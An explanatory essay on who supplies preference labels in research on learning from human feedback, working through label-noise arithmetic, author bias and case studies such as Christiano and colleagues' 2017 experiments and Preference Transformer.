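# Who should provide the preference labels in research on learning from human feedback: authors, paid crowd workers or experts

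## What is a preference label, and who can give one?

Learning from human feedback trains a machine-learning system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's output, and the system learns from their judgements. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward that a designer has to specify beforehand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the human-feedback variant as one in which a person sets the objective and refines it during training. Its applications include robotics, games and large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

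A preference label is usually a person's record that one of two outputs is better, or that they are equal. The pair of outputs is a query, and the person is the labeler. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert explains that labelers compare outputs because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. He adds that developers use preferences where no answer counts as correct, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder.

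Without an answer key, the labels depend heavily on who gives them. An author labeler is someone who wrote the study that uses the labels. A crowd worker is paid to label, has no special knowledge of the task and has no other role in the research. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the subject, as a physician does when judging medical answers, and may also be an author.

### One experiment from start to finish

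*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that later work still cites as a starting point. One task used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should travel to the right. The researchers hid the simulator's built-in reward function from the learning system.

At first, the policy, which is the neural network that controls the robot, produces random movements. Software cuts the robot's behaviour into segments of one to two seconds and pairs them, favouring pairs for which several copies of the reward model give different predictions. The labeler watches both segments and chooses one of them, "tie" or "can't tell". Contractors took three to five seconds per query on average. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment, and the researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

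A second network, the reward model, then learns to score each moment of behaviour so that preferred segments tend to have the higher total. The policy trains on those scores, and the labeler compares new segments of its changed behaviour. This labeling has to continue as the policy changes. When the researchers trained a system to play Pong using only early labels, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and the rallies went on endlessly.

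At the end, the researchers measured each policy on the true reward they had hidden. They compared policies trained on 700 human labels with policies trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a program that could see the true reward, and with policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the robotics task, and did better on one task. These results deserve some caution because each curve for human labels shows a single run, while the others average five.

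For a language model, the query is two answers to the same prompt, and the rest of the loop is much the same. Kaufmann and colleagues list some advantages of fitting the reward model separately from the policy: researchers can test the reward model in isolation, and the policy can keep training on behaviour that nobody has labelled. A newer family of methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, needs the same labels but fits the language model to them directly, without a separate reward model.

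### From a click to a score

The step from comparisons to scores uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives output A a total of a and output B a total of b, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 give the same probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the totals to chess players' Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts how likely each player is to win.

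Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which here is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the gap between the scores has size 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a label that contradicts the model's prediction has nearly three times as much effect on the gap as one that confirms it. For the same reason, a careless click does more damage on an easy query than on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, however obvious the better clip.

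Lambert points out that the fitted score mixes helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the labeler's culture and even the layout of the screen. He also doubts that a single scale can represent people's preferences, because they change over time and can be circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It seems safest to read the score only as a summary of what particular labelers tended to choose under particular instructions.

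### Training labels and evaluation labels

In the Hopper experiment, the researchers used the labels to train the policy and the hidden reward to evaluate it. This was possible only because the task already had a reward function. They also taught Hopper to do backflips, for which no reward function existed. They gave the 900 training labels themselves, in under an hour, and their only evidence of success was their own judgement and the videos.

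Language models, like the backflip, mostly have to be evaluated by human judgment. To decide which of two finished systems is better, researchers commonly show people an answer from each and ask which they prefer. People click in the same way as when they label training data, but these clicks are evaluation labels, used to compare systems rather than train them. Collecting them has also become a business. Lambert reports that Arena, which grew out of a public leaderboard of such comparisons, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

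An accurate evaluation can reveal that bad training labels have made a policy worse, but errors in the evaluation labels directly affect the study's conclusion, and no later stage catches them. A person may therefore be a good source of one kind of label and a poor source of the other. When the same people supply both, the experiment measures how well the system has learned their preferences, which other people may not share.

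### Knowledge and stake

Labelers differ in how much they know about the task and in how much they stand to gain from the result. Ranking them on a single scale of quality, with crowd workers at the bottom and authors or experts at the top, conflates the two.

Knowledge here means understanding what counts as better. Some of it fits into a page of instructions. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors which joint counted as Hopper's centre, that moving it to the right mattered most, and that height settled near-ties. Contractors labelling Atari games had to play the game for five minutes before they began. Such instructions can matter a good deal. For a simulated robot called Ant, the instructions put standing upright first, and the contractors' labels produced better policies than labels computed from the true reward. The researchers attribute this to the instruction, which happened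 to be a useful hint for learning. Other knowledge, such as a physician's, takes years to acquire and can't be taught in a page of instructions.

A labeler's stake in the result depends on their role in the research. An author has a stake because their paper is stronger if their method wins. A crowd worker paid by the query has an interest in finishing quickly, but not in which method wins. A domain expert from outside the team usually has no interest in which method wins either, however much more they know than the crowd worker.

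An author can have both a large stake in the result and a good knowledge of what is being judged. Christiano and his co-authors knew as well as anyone what they meant by a backflip, and they had as much reason as anyone to want to see one. But a machine-learning researcher who judges medical answers from his own system has a large stake and little knowledge. Five minutes of instruction might improve his knowledge but wouldn't reduce his stake.

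A labeler who badly wants an experiment to work has reason to attend to every clip, and may well make fewer mistakes than a bored contractor. This stake in the result becomes a problem when the labeler can tell or guess which output to favour.

### What random errors cost

Inattention mostly produces random errors, which favor either side equally, while a stake in the result produces bias, or errors that favor one side. Ignorance can also produce bias, because a labeler who cannot check a claim may go by how confident it sounds. Random error is much easier to tolerate than bias, as simple algebra shows.

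Take one query, and let p be the probability that a labeler who makes no slips prefers A. Now let each label flip with probability ε, whatever the query and whatever the proper answer. A recorded preference for A can come from a real preference for A that survives, with probability (1 − ε)p, or from a preference for B that flips, with probability ε(1 − p). Adding them gives the observed probability q:

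q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) base their analysis in *Provably Robust DPO* on this model. *ROPO* (2024) derives the same expression as the preference probability that a language model reproduces after ideal DPO training on flipped labels. The 10% allowance for random answers in the 2017 experiment also fits the model, with ε = 0.05, because half of random answers are correct by chance.

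Randomly flipping labels with probability ε moves every preference closer to an even split. A true 60% preference becomes 58% at ε = 0.1 and 52% at ε = 0.4. As long as ε is below one half, the better output still wins on average. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this principle to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988: if a classifier's true error rate is R, its expected error rate against randomly flipped labels is ε + (1 − 2ε)R, so the best classifier on clean labels is also the best on noisy ones.

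A higher ε means that more labels are needed to detect the same preference. With 100 labels on closely matched outputs, the observed share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a true share of 60% is 10 points, or two standard errors, above an even split. At ε = 0.1 the gap falls to 8 points, and it takes about 156 labels for that to equal two standard errors. At ε = 0.4 the gap is 2 points, and it takes 2,500 labels.

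In general, the edge shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, while the sampling noise near an even split hardly changes. The number of labels needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², so each noisy label carries (1 − 2ε)² as much information as a clean one. That fraction is 0.64 when ε = 0.1. When ε = 0.4, it is 0.04, and the experiment needs 25 times as many labels.

Random labeling errors remove a larger share of the information from comparisons in which one option is strongly preferred. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if each label is flipped with probability ε, it keeps a fraction (1 − 2ε)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) of its Fisher information about the difference in reward, where p is the probability that the label favors the first option without errors and q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε is the probability with them. When p = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the fraction is only about 0.25.

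The same squared factor applies to training. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their version of DPO, which corrects for a known flip rate ε, needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs on clean data. They also trained a small language model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 labelled pairs, flipping each label with probability 0.4, and scored the results with the sentiment classifier that had supplied the original labels. When they trained with a separate reward model, the average score fell from 0.99 on clean labels to 0.78 on flipped ones, and correcting for the flips raised it to 0.94. This loss is milder than the formula's factor of 25 at that flip rate might suggest, but the task was easy and the researchers had already removed pairs with close scores.

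### Where the arithmetic stops working

This holds only if the errors are symmetric, as likely to turn A into B as B into A, and independent of one another and of the query's content. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work that puts the noise in one of Anthropic's widely used preference datasets above 25%. At ε = 0.25 the factor would be 0.25, so a study would need four times as many labels. Whether this calculation applies depends on the kind of noise. The paper distinguishes mislabelling from uncertainty, which is concentrated in queries where the two answers are almost equally good.

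The observed labels alone are not enough to separate true preference from labeling error. If 58% of labels favor one response, the true preference could be 58% with no labels flipped, or 60% with one label in ten flipped. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate, ε, is known, and suggest tuning it by trial in practice.

Errors that depend on the query can make remedies designed for random errors fail. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, corrupted between 10% and 40% of the labels in simulated robot tasks. In some conditions the errors fell mainly on segments that looked alike, and in others on segments that differed in how violently the robot moved. They tested RIME, a method that tries to detect and filter out wrong labels. It did significantly worse under some of these patterns, and methods with no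 filter beat it in most settings. On one walking task, however, a patterned error was easier to detect than random flips. A program made most of these errors, so the study is much weaker evidence of how often people make patterned errors than of what such errors would do.

Labeling errors are also unlikely to be independent when one person gives all the labels. If that person has misread the instructions, they will repeat the same mistake across hundreds of queries, and averaging will not remove it.

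*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that randomly swapping the two members of a pair turns asymmetric label flips into symmetric ones. This would work for a labeler who favors whichever output appears on the left, but not for one who favors one arm, because that bias stays with the arm's outputs whichever side they appear on.

Suppose an author's method is slightly worse than the one it is compared with, and a neutral labeler would prefer its output 45% of the time. The author records every win correctly but scores one loss in five as a win. The share of wrong labels is 0.2 × 0.55, or 11%, about the level that looked harmless above, but the recorded win rate is 56%. Random flips at the same 11% rate would have given 46%, and the method would still have lost. Collecting ten times as many labels would reduce the sampling error in either figure,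 but it would not remove the author's bias, so the 56% would only look more trustworthy.

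## Who did the labelling in published experiments?

Readers need to know who gave the labels to judge whether an author's bias could have entered an experiment. Robotics and game-playing papers often report this in a figure caption or an appendix, and sometimes they omit it. A paper may also use several kinds of labeler, so that its measured results come from one group and its most striking demonstration from another.

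### Contractors for most tasks, authors for the rest

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that people without expertise could use, so they relied on contractors for most of their tasks. The contractors read one or two sentences about the goal and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of segments. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers thank four contractors by name, as well as "other contractors", but do not say how many worked on each task or in total.

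In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm labelled six of the eight simulated robotics tasks. An author labelled the other two: Reacher, in which a robot arm has to hold a green dot close to a red one, and Cheetah, in which a robot has to run to the right as fast as it can. The paper's only explanation, in a figure caption, is "due to time constraints".

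The labelling itself can't have been much of a burden. At three to five seconds per query, 700 labels take 35 to 58 minutes, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Scheduling seems a more likely obstacle, though this is a guess based on contractors having to sign up for slots in a spreadsheet.

Using an author instead of contractors probably did limited harm for Reacher and Cheetah. The author supplied only training labels and could not raise the score on the hidden reward by liking the result. But an author knows what the hidden reward measures and how the reward model learns from each clip, and can label with both in mind, even without meaning to. The two results show what a well-informed labeler can teach, but they are weak evidence about contractors. No task had labels from both an author and a contractor, so the experiment cannot be used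 to compare them.

The authors also gave all the labels for the behaviours that had no reward function. Besides the backflip, they used 800 queries to teach a robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a system playing the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars. The system did this for a substantial part of each game, although changes in the background disrupted its driving. The contractors' instructions include an entry for this version of Enduro, so contractors may also have labelled it, but the authors credit the behaviour they report to their own labels.

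The people who chose the goal also gave the labels and judged the result, so the experiment did not test whether a non-expert can teach a robot to do backflips in an hour. A non-expert may well be able to, since a backflip is easy to recognise. But a reader could easily conclude that the paper showed this, because its abstract describes the preferences as "non-expert" and also reports complex new behaviours from about an hour of human time.

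### Why human labels often did worse than a program's

The program that labelled queries from the hidden reward is a scripted teacher. For each of seven Atari games, the researchers trained a system on 5,500 human labels. On most games, the human labels worked about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and they often matched the results of 40% fewer scripted labels.

If random slips were the only cause, the formula for noisy labels would give a rough estimate of the error rate. A label carrying 60% of the information of a clean one corresponds to (1 − 2ε)² = 0.6, or an error rate of about 11%. In the worst robotics case, where human labels were half as efficient, the rate would be about 15%. These figures assume closely matched segments and would be lower for easier queries.

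Christiano and colleagues suggest that labelling mistakes were only part of the problem. Several contractors sometimes labelled the same run and may have applied different standards. They also worked at an uneven pace. The software is meant to spread its queries over the whole of training, with many at the start and fewer later. If a contractor labels a large batch in one sitting and then stops, too many of the labels describe the policy's behaviour at that time. Even if every label is correct, the reward model will have been trained on little of the behaviour that comes later. The researchers attribute the irregular progress on Hopper to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule.

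A scripted teacher gives labels immediately and by a fixed standard, so it avoids all of these problems. The researchers expected that better management of outsourced labelling could reduce the inconsistency and the uneven pace. They did not measure how much each cause contributed. Each game also had only one run with human labels, compared with an average of three with the scripted teacher, so chance could also explain some of the gap. The gap therefore does not measure how often contractors chose the wrong clip.

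How well human labels worked depended heavily on the game. In Q*bert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, and the researchers note that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. In Enduro, the policy trained on human labels beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's true score. A system that starts by driving at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns points to learn from, but human labelers tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing. Labels from a scripted teacher, though perfectly accurate about the reward function, are not always the most useful ones to learn from.

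### When outsiders repeat an author's result

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used an author as the labeler for one demonstration and then had other people repeat it. Their system learns entirely from recorded behaviour. It picks pairs of segments from the recording, the labeler states which one they prefer, and the system trains a policy without further trial and error.

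For the demonstration, one of the authors labelled pairs of segments from a recording of an agent travelling between random points in an open maze. The aim was to teach the agent to circle the maze counter-clockwise. The trained policy circled it repeatedly, even though no segment in the recording contained a complete circuit.

The researchers then recruited six participants, and all six taught the agent an orbit that the researchers call nearly identical to their own. This is much better evidence than the author's labels alone, because it suggests that success did not depend on one author's judgement. However, the researchers judged the likeness by eye, and they don't describe how they found the participants, who could have been strangers or colleagues. Counter-clockwise motion is also a very easy goal to recognise.

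The participants also labelled a second maze task, this time with a numerical score, and the results were less clear. Shin and colleagues recommend choosing the queries on which several reward models disagree. With a scripted teacher on this maze, that approach scored 86.4, against 71.6 for randomly chosen queries, on a scale where training on the true reward scores 100. With labels from individual participants, random queries did slightly better, averaging 119.8 against 117.3 on a different scale, where the true reward gives 134.6. When the researchers pooled all six participants' labels, the two approaches tied.

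They attribute the change to the small pool. Each participant had labelled only 100 queries, which left the system little to choose from. This is plausible, but the labeller and the pool size changed at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether an advantage measured with a scripted teacher would hold with real people.

### Programs and unnamed teachers

Many studies avoid the difficulty by using few human labels or none. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) focuses on labels from an oracle with access to true rewards or similar expert measures. Shin and colleagues used scripted labels for their main benchmark because these made it easier to compare ways of choosing queries.

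Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also relied mostly on scripted labels in simulation, but they tested their method on a real robot arm with labels from "a human teacher". The method infers thousands of extra labels from how closely unlabelled pairs resemble the few labelled ones. The teacher gave five labels for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. With the extra labels, the arm lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten. With the human labels alone, it succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task.

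With only five labels, one mistake makes a fifth of them wrong, and the method may spread that error to many of the guessed labels. Who the teacher was could therefore matter a good deal, but the main text gives no further description. The outcome is at least easy to check, since the arm either lifts the banana or does not. But with only ten attempts per task, the difference between seven successes and five could easily be chance.

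The table lists who gave the labels in these studies. It leaves out labels that researchers took over from earlier work.

| Study and task | Who labelled | Number of people | Relation to the authors | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: six robotics tasks and the Atari games | Contractors | Four named, plus others | Outside contractors | A method that non-experts can use |
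| Christiano and colleagues: Reacher and Cheetah | An author | One | Author | Time constraints |
| Christiano and colleagues: three behaviours without a reward function | The authors | Not given | Authors | None |
| Shin and colleagues: benchmark tasks | Scripted teacher | None | None | Easier comparison of ways to choose queries |
| Shin and colleagues: orbiting a maze | An author | One | Author | None |
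| Shin and colleagues: pilot study | Recruited participants | Six | Not described | None |
| Luu and colleagues: real robot arm | "A human teacher" | Apparently one | Not described | None |
| Taranovic and colleagues: main setting | Oracle with expert measures | None | None | Focus on informative preferences |

In the table, authors mainly labelled tasks that had no reward function, so somebody had to decide what counted as good. Learning from preferences is most useful for these tasks, but readers are least able to check the labels.

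### How a set of labels lost its authors

Readers can also lose track of who provided the labels when other researchers reuse them. In 2023, Kim and colleagues introduced a reward model called Preference Transformer, trained it on human preference labels they had provided personally, and released the labels. Other researchers now often use these labels to test methods that learn from recorded robot behaviour.

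Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) used these labels in *Beyond Reward* to test a method that trains a policy without a separate reward model. They attribute the labels to an "actual human familiar with robotic tasks". Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, call the labelers "domain experts who are given specific criteria". They use the same sentence to describe another set of labels, for kitchen tasks, that a different team had made. Luu and colleagues say only "human labels", which they used for one Hopper dataset on which scripted labels had not worked even in large numbers.

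None of these descriptions is false. Someone who publishes on robot learning is familiar with robotic tasks and can fairly be called a domain expert. But most readers would probably take "domain expert" to mean an outsider with nothing to gain. Saying that the labelers "are given" criteria strengthens that impression, because it suggests that one group wrote the criteria and another applied them. Without the word "author", readers can tell that the labelers knew the field, but not that they had a stake in the results.

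The labellers' stake in the results is less of a concern for later papers that reuse their labels. Kim and colleagues labelled pairs of segments from existing recordings before the later teams had tested their methods on them, so they could hardly have favoured an algorithm they were not judging. In that respect, a reused label set is safer than fresh labels from the new paper's own authors.

Reusing labels cannot provide a second opinion. If the original labelers had an unusual idea of how a robot ought to hop, that idea affects every paper that uses their labels. Three successful papers would then have tested algorithms three times but the labels only once. A reader who takes the descriptions at face value could mistake the papers for evidence from several independent groups of experts.

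The wording also affects how people interpret experiments on labeling errors. Rajaram and colleagues flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that expressed a preference and compared how well several methods performed. They call the unaltered labels the 0% condition and in places describe them as free of mistakes. Yet they also observe that human labels frequently disagree with the true reward, and that many poor segments may carry a "preferred" label. Some of that disagreement is probably error, though some may be legitimate.

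If one original label in ten is wrong, the 0% condition has 10% errors. The 20% condition has 26% rather than 30%, because some of the flips correct existing mistakes. The comparison between methods is still fair, because all of them learn from the same labels. But the percentages count only the errors that the researchers added, so they are not the total share of mistakes a method can tolerate in a team's own data.

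A good final score also doesn't show that the labels were good. When Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in one recorded Hopper dataset with the same constant, their policy scored 1,127, compared with 1,046 for the true reward and 18 for random movement. The dataset already contained enough good behaviour for the policy to do well by copying it. A bad reward model can still lower the score. Luu and colleagues used a different learning algorithm on a Hopper dataset of the same type, and found that a standard method trained on only ten human labels scored 36.5, compared with 87.5 for the true reward. A high score on such a task therefore shows that the labels did not badly mislead the policy, but it is weak evidence that the policy learned anything from them.

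## What can go wrong when authors label their own method's queries?

How an author can favour their own method depends on what the query shows. Some queries compare two competing methods, while others show two segments from the same method, so the answer is not a choice between methods.

### Choosing between two methods

An author who recognises their own method's output in an evaluation query can choose it even when it is worse. In the earlier example, scoring one loss in five as a win was enough to make the worse method look better.

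An author can also bias the result while labeling every clear case correctly. Suppose an author compares their method with another on 100 queries. Each method is plainly better on 30, and the other 40 are too close to call. If a tie counts as half a vote for each method, an impartial labeler reports a 50% win rate. An author who finds some small reason to prefer their own method in ten of the close cases reports 55%, or 57% if they exclude the remaining ties. A critic who checked those ten labels could not show that any of them was wrong. Letting authors skip queries makes the problem worse, because any loss they skip as unclear is left out of the win rate.

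### Labelling a single method's behaviour

When a robotics study compares two methods, both segments in a training query usually come from the same method's policy. A dishonest answer would only make that method's reward model worse, but the author can still give one method better labels than the other.

Suppose an author labels 500 queries for their new method and 500 for a baseline. They work carefully on the new method and get 5% wrong, then hurry through the baseline and get 15% wrong. Under the (1 − 2ε)² rule for closely matched pairs, each label carries 0.81 of the information in a clean label for the new method, but only 0.49 for the baseline. The baseline's 500 labels therefore carry as much information as 500 × 0.49 / 0.81, or about 300, of the new method's. If the two algorithms were equally good, the new one would match the baseline with 40% fewer labels, and the author would probably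 report a gain in efficiency.

The handicap is larger on easy queries. If a labeler who makes no slips would prefer one segment 95% of the time, the baseline's 500 labels are worth only about 170 by the full formula for Fisher information.

These error rates are hypothetical, and measuring real ones would require reference labels for each arm's queries. An author could produce different error rates unintentionally by labeling the new method's queries in the morning, curious about how it is doing, and the baseline's at the end of the day.

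An author in a hurry can easily mark a tie when one segment is better. If the reward model gives the better segment a total of 2 and the other a total of 1, a correct label pushes the totals apart with a gradient of 0.27, while a tie pulls them together with a gradient of 0.23. One careless tie therefore nearly cancels one correct label. Skipping queries can also bias the comparison. An author who skips the confusing queries from their own method but guesses at the baseline's will have a lower error rate on their own method. If the paper counts only the labels, rather than all the queries shown, both methods will seem to have had the same budget.

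The author may also decide when to stop training and whether to relabel. A policy's performance often rises and falls during training, and an author who can see this might end the new method's run after a good stretch but let the baseline run to its planned length. Or they might blame a disappointing policy on poor labels and label again. Suppose that fresh sets of labels for the same method would give final scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. Keeping the set that gives the better score out of two raises the expected score by about 5.6 points, even if every label is honest. Only the new method gets this gain if the baseline is labeled just once.

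### What an author knows

Even an author who treats every arm of the experiment alike may label differently from the people who would later use the method, because the author knows what the reward model can represent, what the agent can do and how the benchmark will score it.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to label in a way that suits a particular reward model in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants compared segments of a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Most reward models assume that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher total reward. But people may prefer a segment in which the vehicle heads for its destination to one in which it picks up a coin without heading there.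 A rival model therefore assumes that people judge by regret, which is how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions.

The researchers randomly assigned recruits to three groups and kept ten people in each. One group learned to work out the total reward and label by it, practising on 18 pairs with feedback on 12. Another learned a rule equivalent to regret, and a control group learned only the game. Each group then labelled the same 500 pairs, 50 per person. The total-reward rule matched 75.5% of the labels from people who had learned it and 53.7% of the control group's. The regret rule matched 75.4% of the labels from people who had learned it and 68.8% of the control group's.

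Each group had only ten people left after the researchers discarded 19 of 49 participants for poor comprehension or inattention. They removed nine of the 19 people in each of the control and total-reward groups but only one of 11 in the regret group, which makes the regret result harder to interpret. The trained groups also answered a different question on screen, so the lessons may not explain the whole effect. In a separate experiment with nine people per group, changing only the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with the total-reward rule from 54.8% to 65.2%.

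People who had learned the total-reward rule mostly labelled by it, but when the researchers asked them after the main experiment how often they agreed with it, the average answer was 4.2 on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant "always agreed". The habit could also carry over to a new task. In a follow-up, people learned the rule on the delivery game and then labelled a different game with different rewards. Their labels matched the rule 86.3% of the time, against 60.0% for a control group. Training in regret made no difference in the second game.

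Someone who designed a reward model needs no such lessons, and would probably find it hard to label as if they had never seen the model. Their labels may therefore fit it better than a stranger's would. A closer fit doesn't always lead to better behaviour. In the main experiment, labels from the total-reward group often produced poor reward functions, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute at least partly to the queries lacking certain kinds of segment. But the trained labels did help in the other training conditions. The danger is greatest when the arms make different assumptions about how people judge, because labels that suit one arm may put the other at a disadvantage.

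Labelers' beliefs about the agent's abilities matter too. A short road beside a cliff is the better choice only for a driver who never slips. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take this into account when they label. They showed some participants a video of a simulated self-driving car overtaking safely and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

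Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 per group. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In a random pair with one person from each group, the crash viewer was 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, so the study is weaker evidence that a single impression changes an ordinary labeler's answers than that opposite impressions make people's answers diverge.

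None of these participants had built the car. An author may have watched an agent fail for months, which is presumably a stronger lesson than one video, though the study didn't measure the difference. Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to show why a labeller's belief about the agent matters. A program labelled routes across a small grid with a goal and a cliff, assuming that the agent acted at random a certain share of the time. When the agent never acted at random, labels based on the correct belief led to an average return of 7.9, and labels that assumed 10% random actions led to 3.5. But the correct belief did not always give the best result. When the agent did act at random 10% of the time, labels that assumed no random actions led to 3.1, and labels that assumed the correct 10% led to 1.5.

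An author with realistic expectations of an algorithm may get a better policy from it than an outsider would. The author's expectations could also bias a comparison if the author expects the baseline to be clumsy, and so rewards caution in the baseline and speed in the new method.

### One set of labels for every arm

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) provided the labels for *Preference Transformer* themselves because, they argued, control tasks need better feedback than tasks in other fields such as language, training outside labelers takes substantial effort, and labels from platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk can be noisy. They expected their own labels to be clean because they knew robotics and the tasks well. They left a test with crowd workers to future work.

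They wanted to show that a new kind of reward model learns more from human labels. The usual simple model considers only the robot's current state and action, and weights every moment equally. Their transformer also considers what happened earlier in the segment, and can weight some moments more than others. They compared the two, along with an older type of network with a memory.

The design avoids many of the problems with training labels. Kim and colleagues drew pairs of three-second segments uniformly at random from existing recordings, so no method influenced which queries they saw. They trained all three reward models on the same labels, so nobody could favor the transformer by labeling its queries more carefully, skipping its hard ones or correcting only its labels.

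Christiano and colleagues could not have used a shared set of queries in quite the same way, because their queries came from each policy's changing behaviour. Once the policies in two arms begin to behave differently, labels for one apply to behaviour that the other may never show. A shared set works best when the behaviour is recorded before the experiment starts.

It also can't remove the effects of what the authors know. In the AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The written instructions told the labeler to mark down a robot that was falling or heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other robot. Kim and colleagues attribute the transformer's success on these tasks to its ability to capture this kind of context, including the robot's direction. The instruction is sensible because direction matters in a maze, but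 the same people decided what the new model should capture and what the labels should reward.

The instructions for Hopper were to move as far right as possible while using little energy. The benchmark rewards forward speed and staying upright and penalizes effort, so the labeler's instructions were close to the scoring rule. This probably helps every method compared, so it matters less for choosing between reward models than for another of the paper's conclusions, that human labels can almost replace the benchmark's own reward.

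Kim and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 labels, depending on the task, and don't say whether they fixed these numbers before seeing any scores. If they didn't, they could have settled on a number that happened to suit one arm, even with shared labels. They also report at most ten minutes of human time for some tasks with 500 queries, which is at most 1.2 seconds per query, although each clip lasts three seconds. Either one of those figures is wrong or the labelling was hastier than the word "clean" suggests.

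The researchers ran each method eight times on the same labels. Their error bars therefore show how much the scores vary between training runs, but not how much they would change if another author had labelled the queries, or if the same author had labelled them a week later.

In one demonstration, the two methods probably did not learn from a shared set of labels, which would have made it harder for the labeler to favour one of them. To teach Hopper a double backflip, Kim and colleagues used 300 labels in three rounds, with new behaviour from the robot between rounds, and found that three rounds were enough. They report that a robot with the simple reward model failed to learn the trick. They describe the procedure only for the transformer, so we don't know how many labels the simple model received, whether those labels were for its own robot's behaviour, or when the labeler gave up on it.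 The author could have favoured the new method by labeling more carefully for it or by choosing when to stop, and there is no benchmark score to check the result against.

The authors also judged the trained robots. For each of the four AntMaze tasks, they compared 40 pairs of trajectories, one from each method's robot, with the method names removed, and they preferred the transformer's robots. They skipped a pair if both robots had failed equally. On the hardest maze, the transformer scored 19.6 and the simple model 5.9, where the score is in effect the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. If the attempts were independent, both robots would have failed in about three-quarters of the pairs, leaving some ten out of 40 unless the authors drew replacements. They also had to decide what counted as failing equally. This matters little here because the benchmark scores also favour the transformer,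 but without those scores the whole comparison would depend on the authors' decisions about which pairs to skip.

### The same mazes with other labelers

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) later tested a simple reward model and a transformer on the same mazes with labels from paid crowd workers. Both teams used version 2 of the benchmark and trained the policy with the same algorithm, IQL. The table averages scores over the four medium and large mazes.

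| Study | Who labelled | Simple reward model | Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Authors | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | Scripted teacher | about 26 | about 50 | 58.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd workers | 51.7 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Scripted teacher | 57.5 | 52.7 | 52.9 |

The transformer led by 29 points with author labels but had no lead with crowd labels. A reader who saw only those two rows might well suspect that the authors had labelled in a way that favoured their own model.

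The results with scripted teachers make this unlikely for the mazes. A program has no stake in the result, yet with its labels the transformer led by about 24 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment and had no lead in the later one. With scripted labels, the simple model scored about 31 points higher in the later study than in the earlier one, which is almost exactly the difference between its scores with author labels and with crowd labels. Within each study, the simple model scored about six points lower with human labels than with scripted ones, whether the people were authors or crowd workers.

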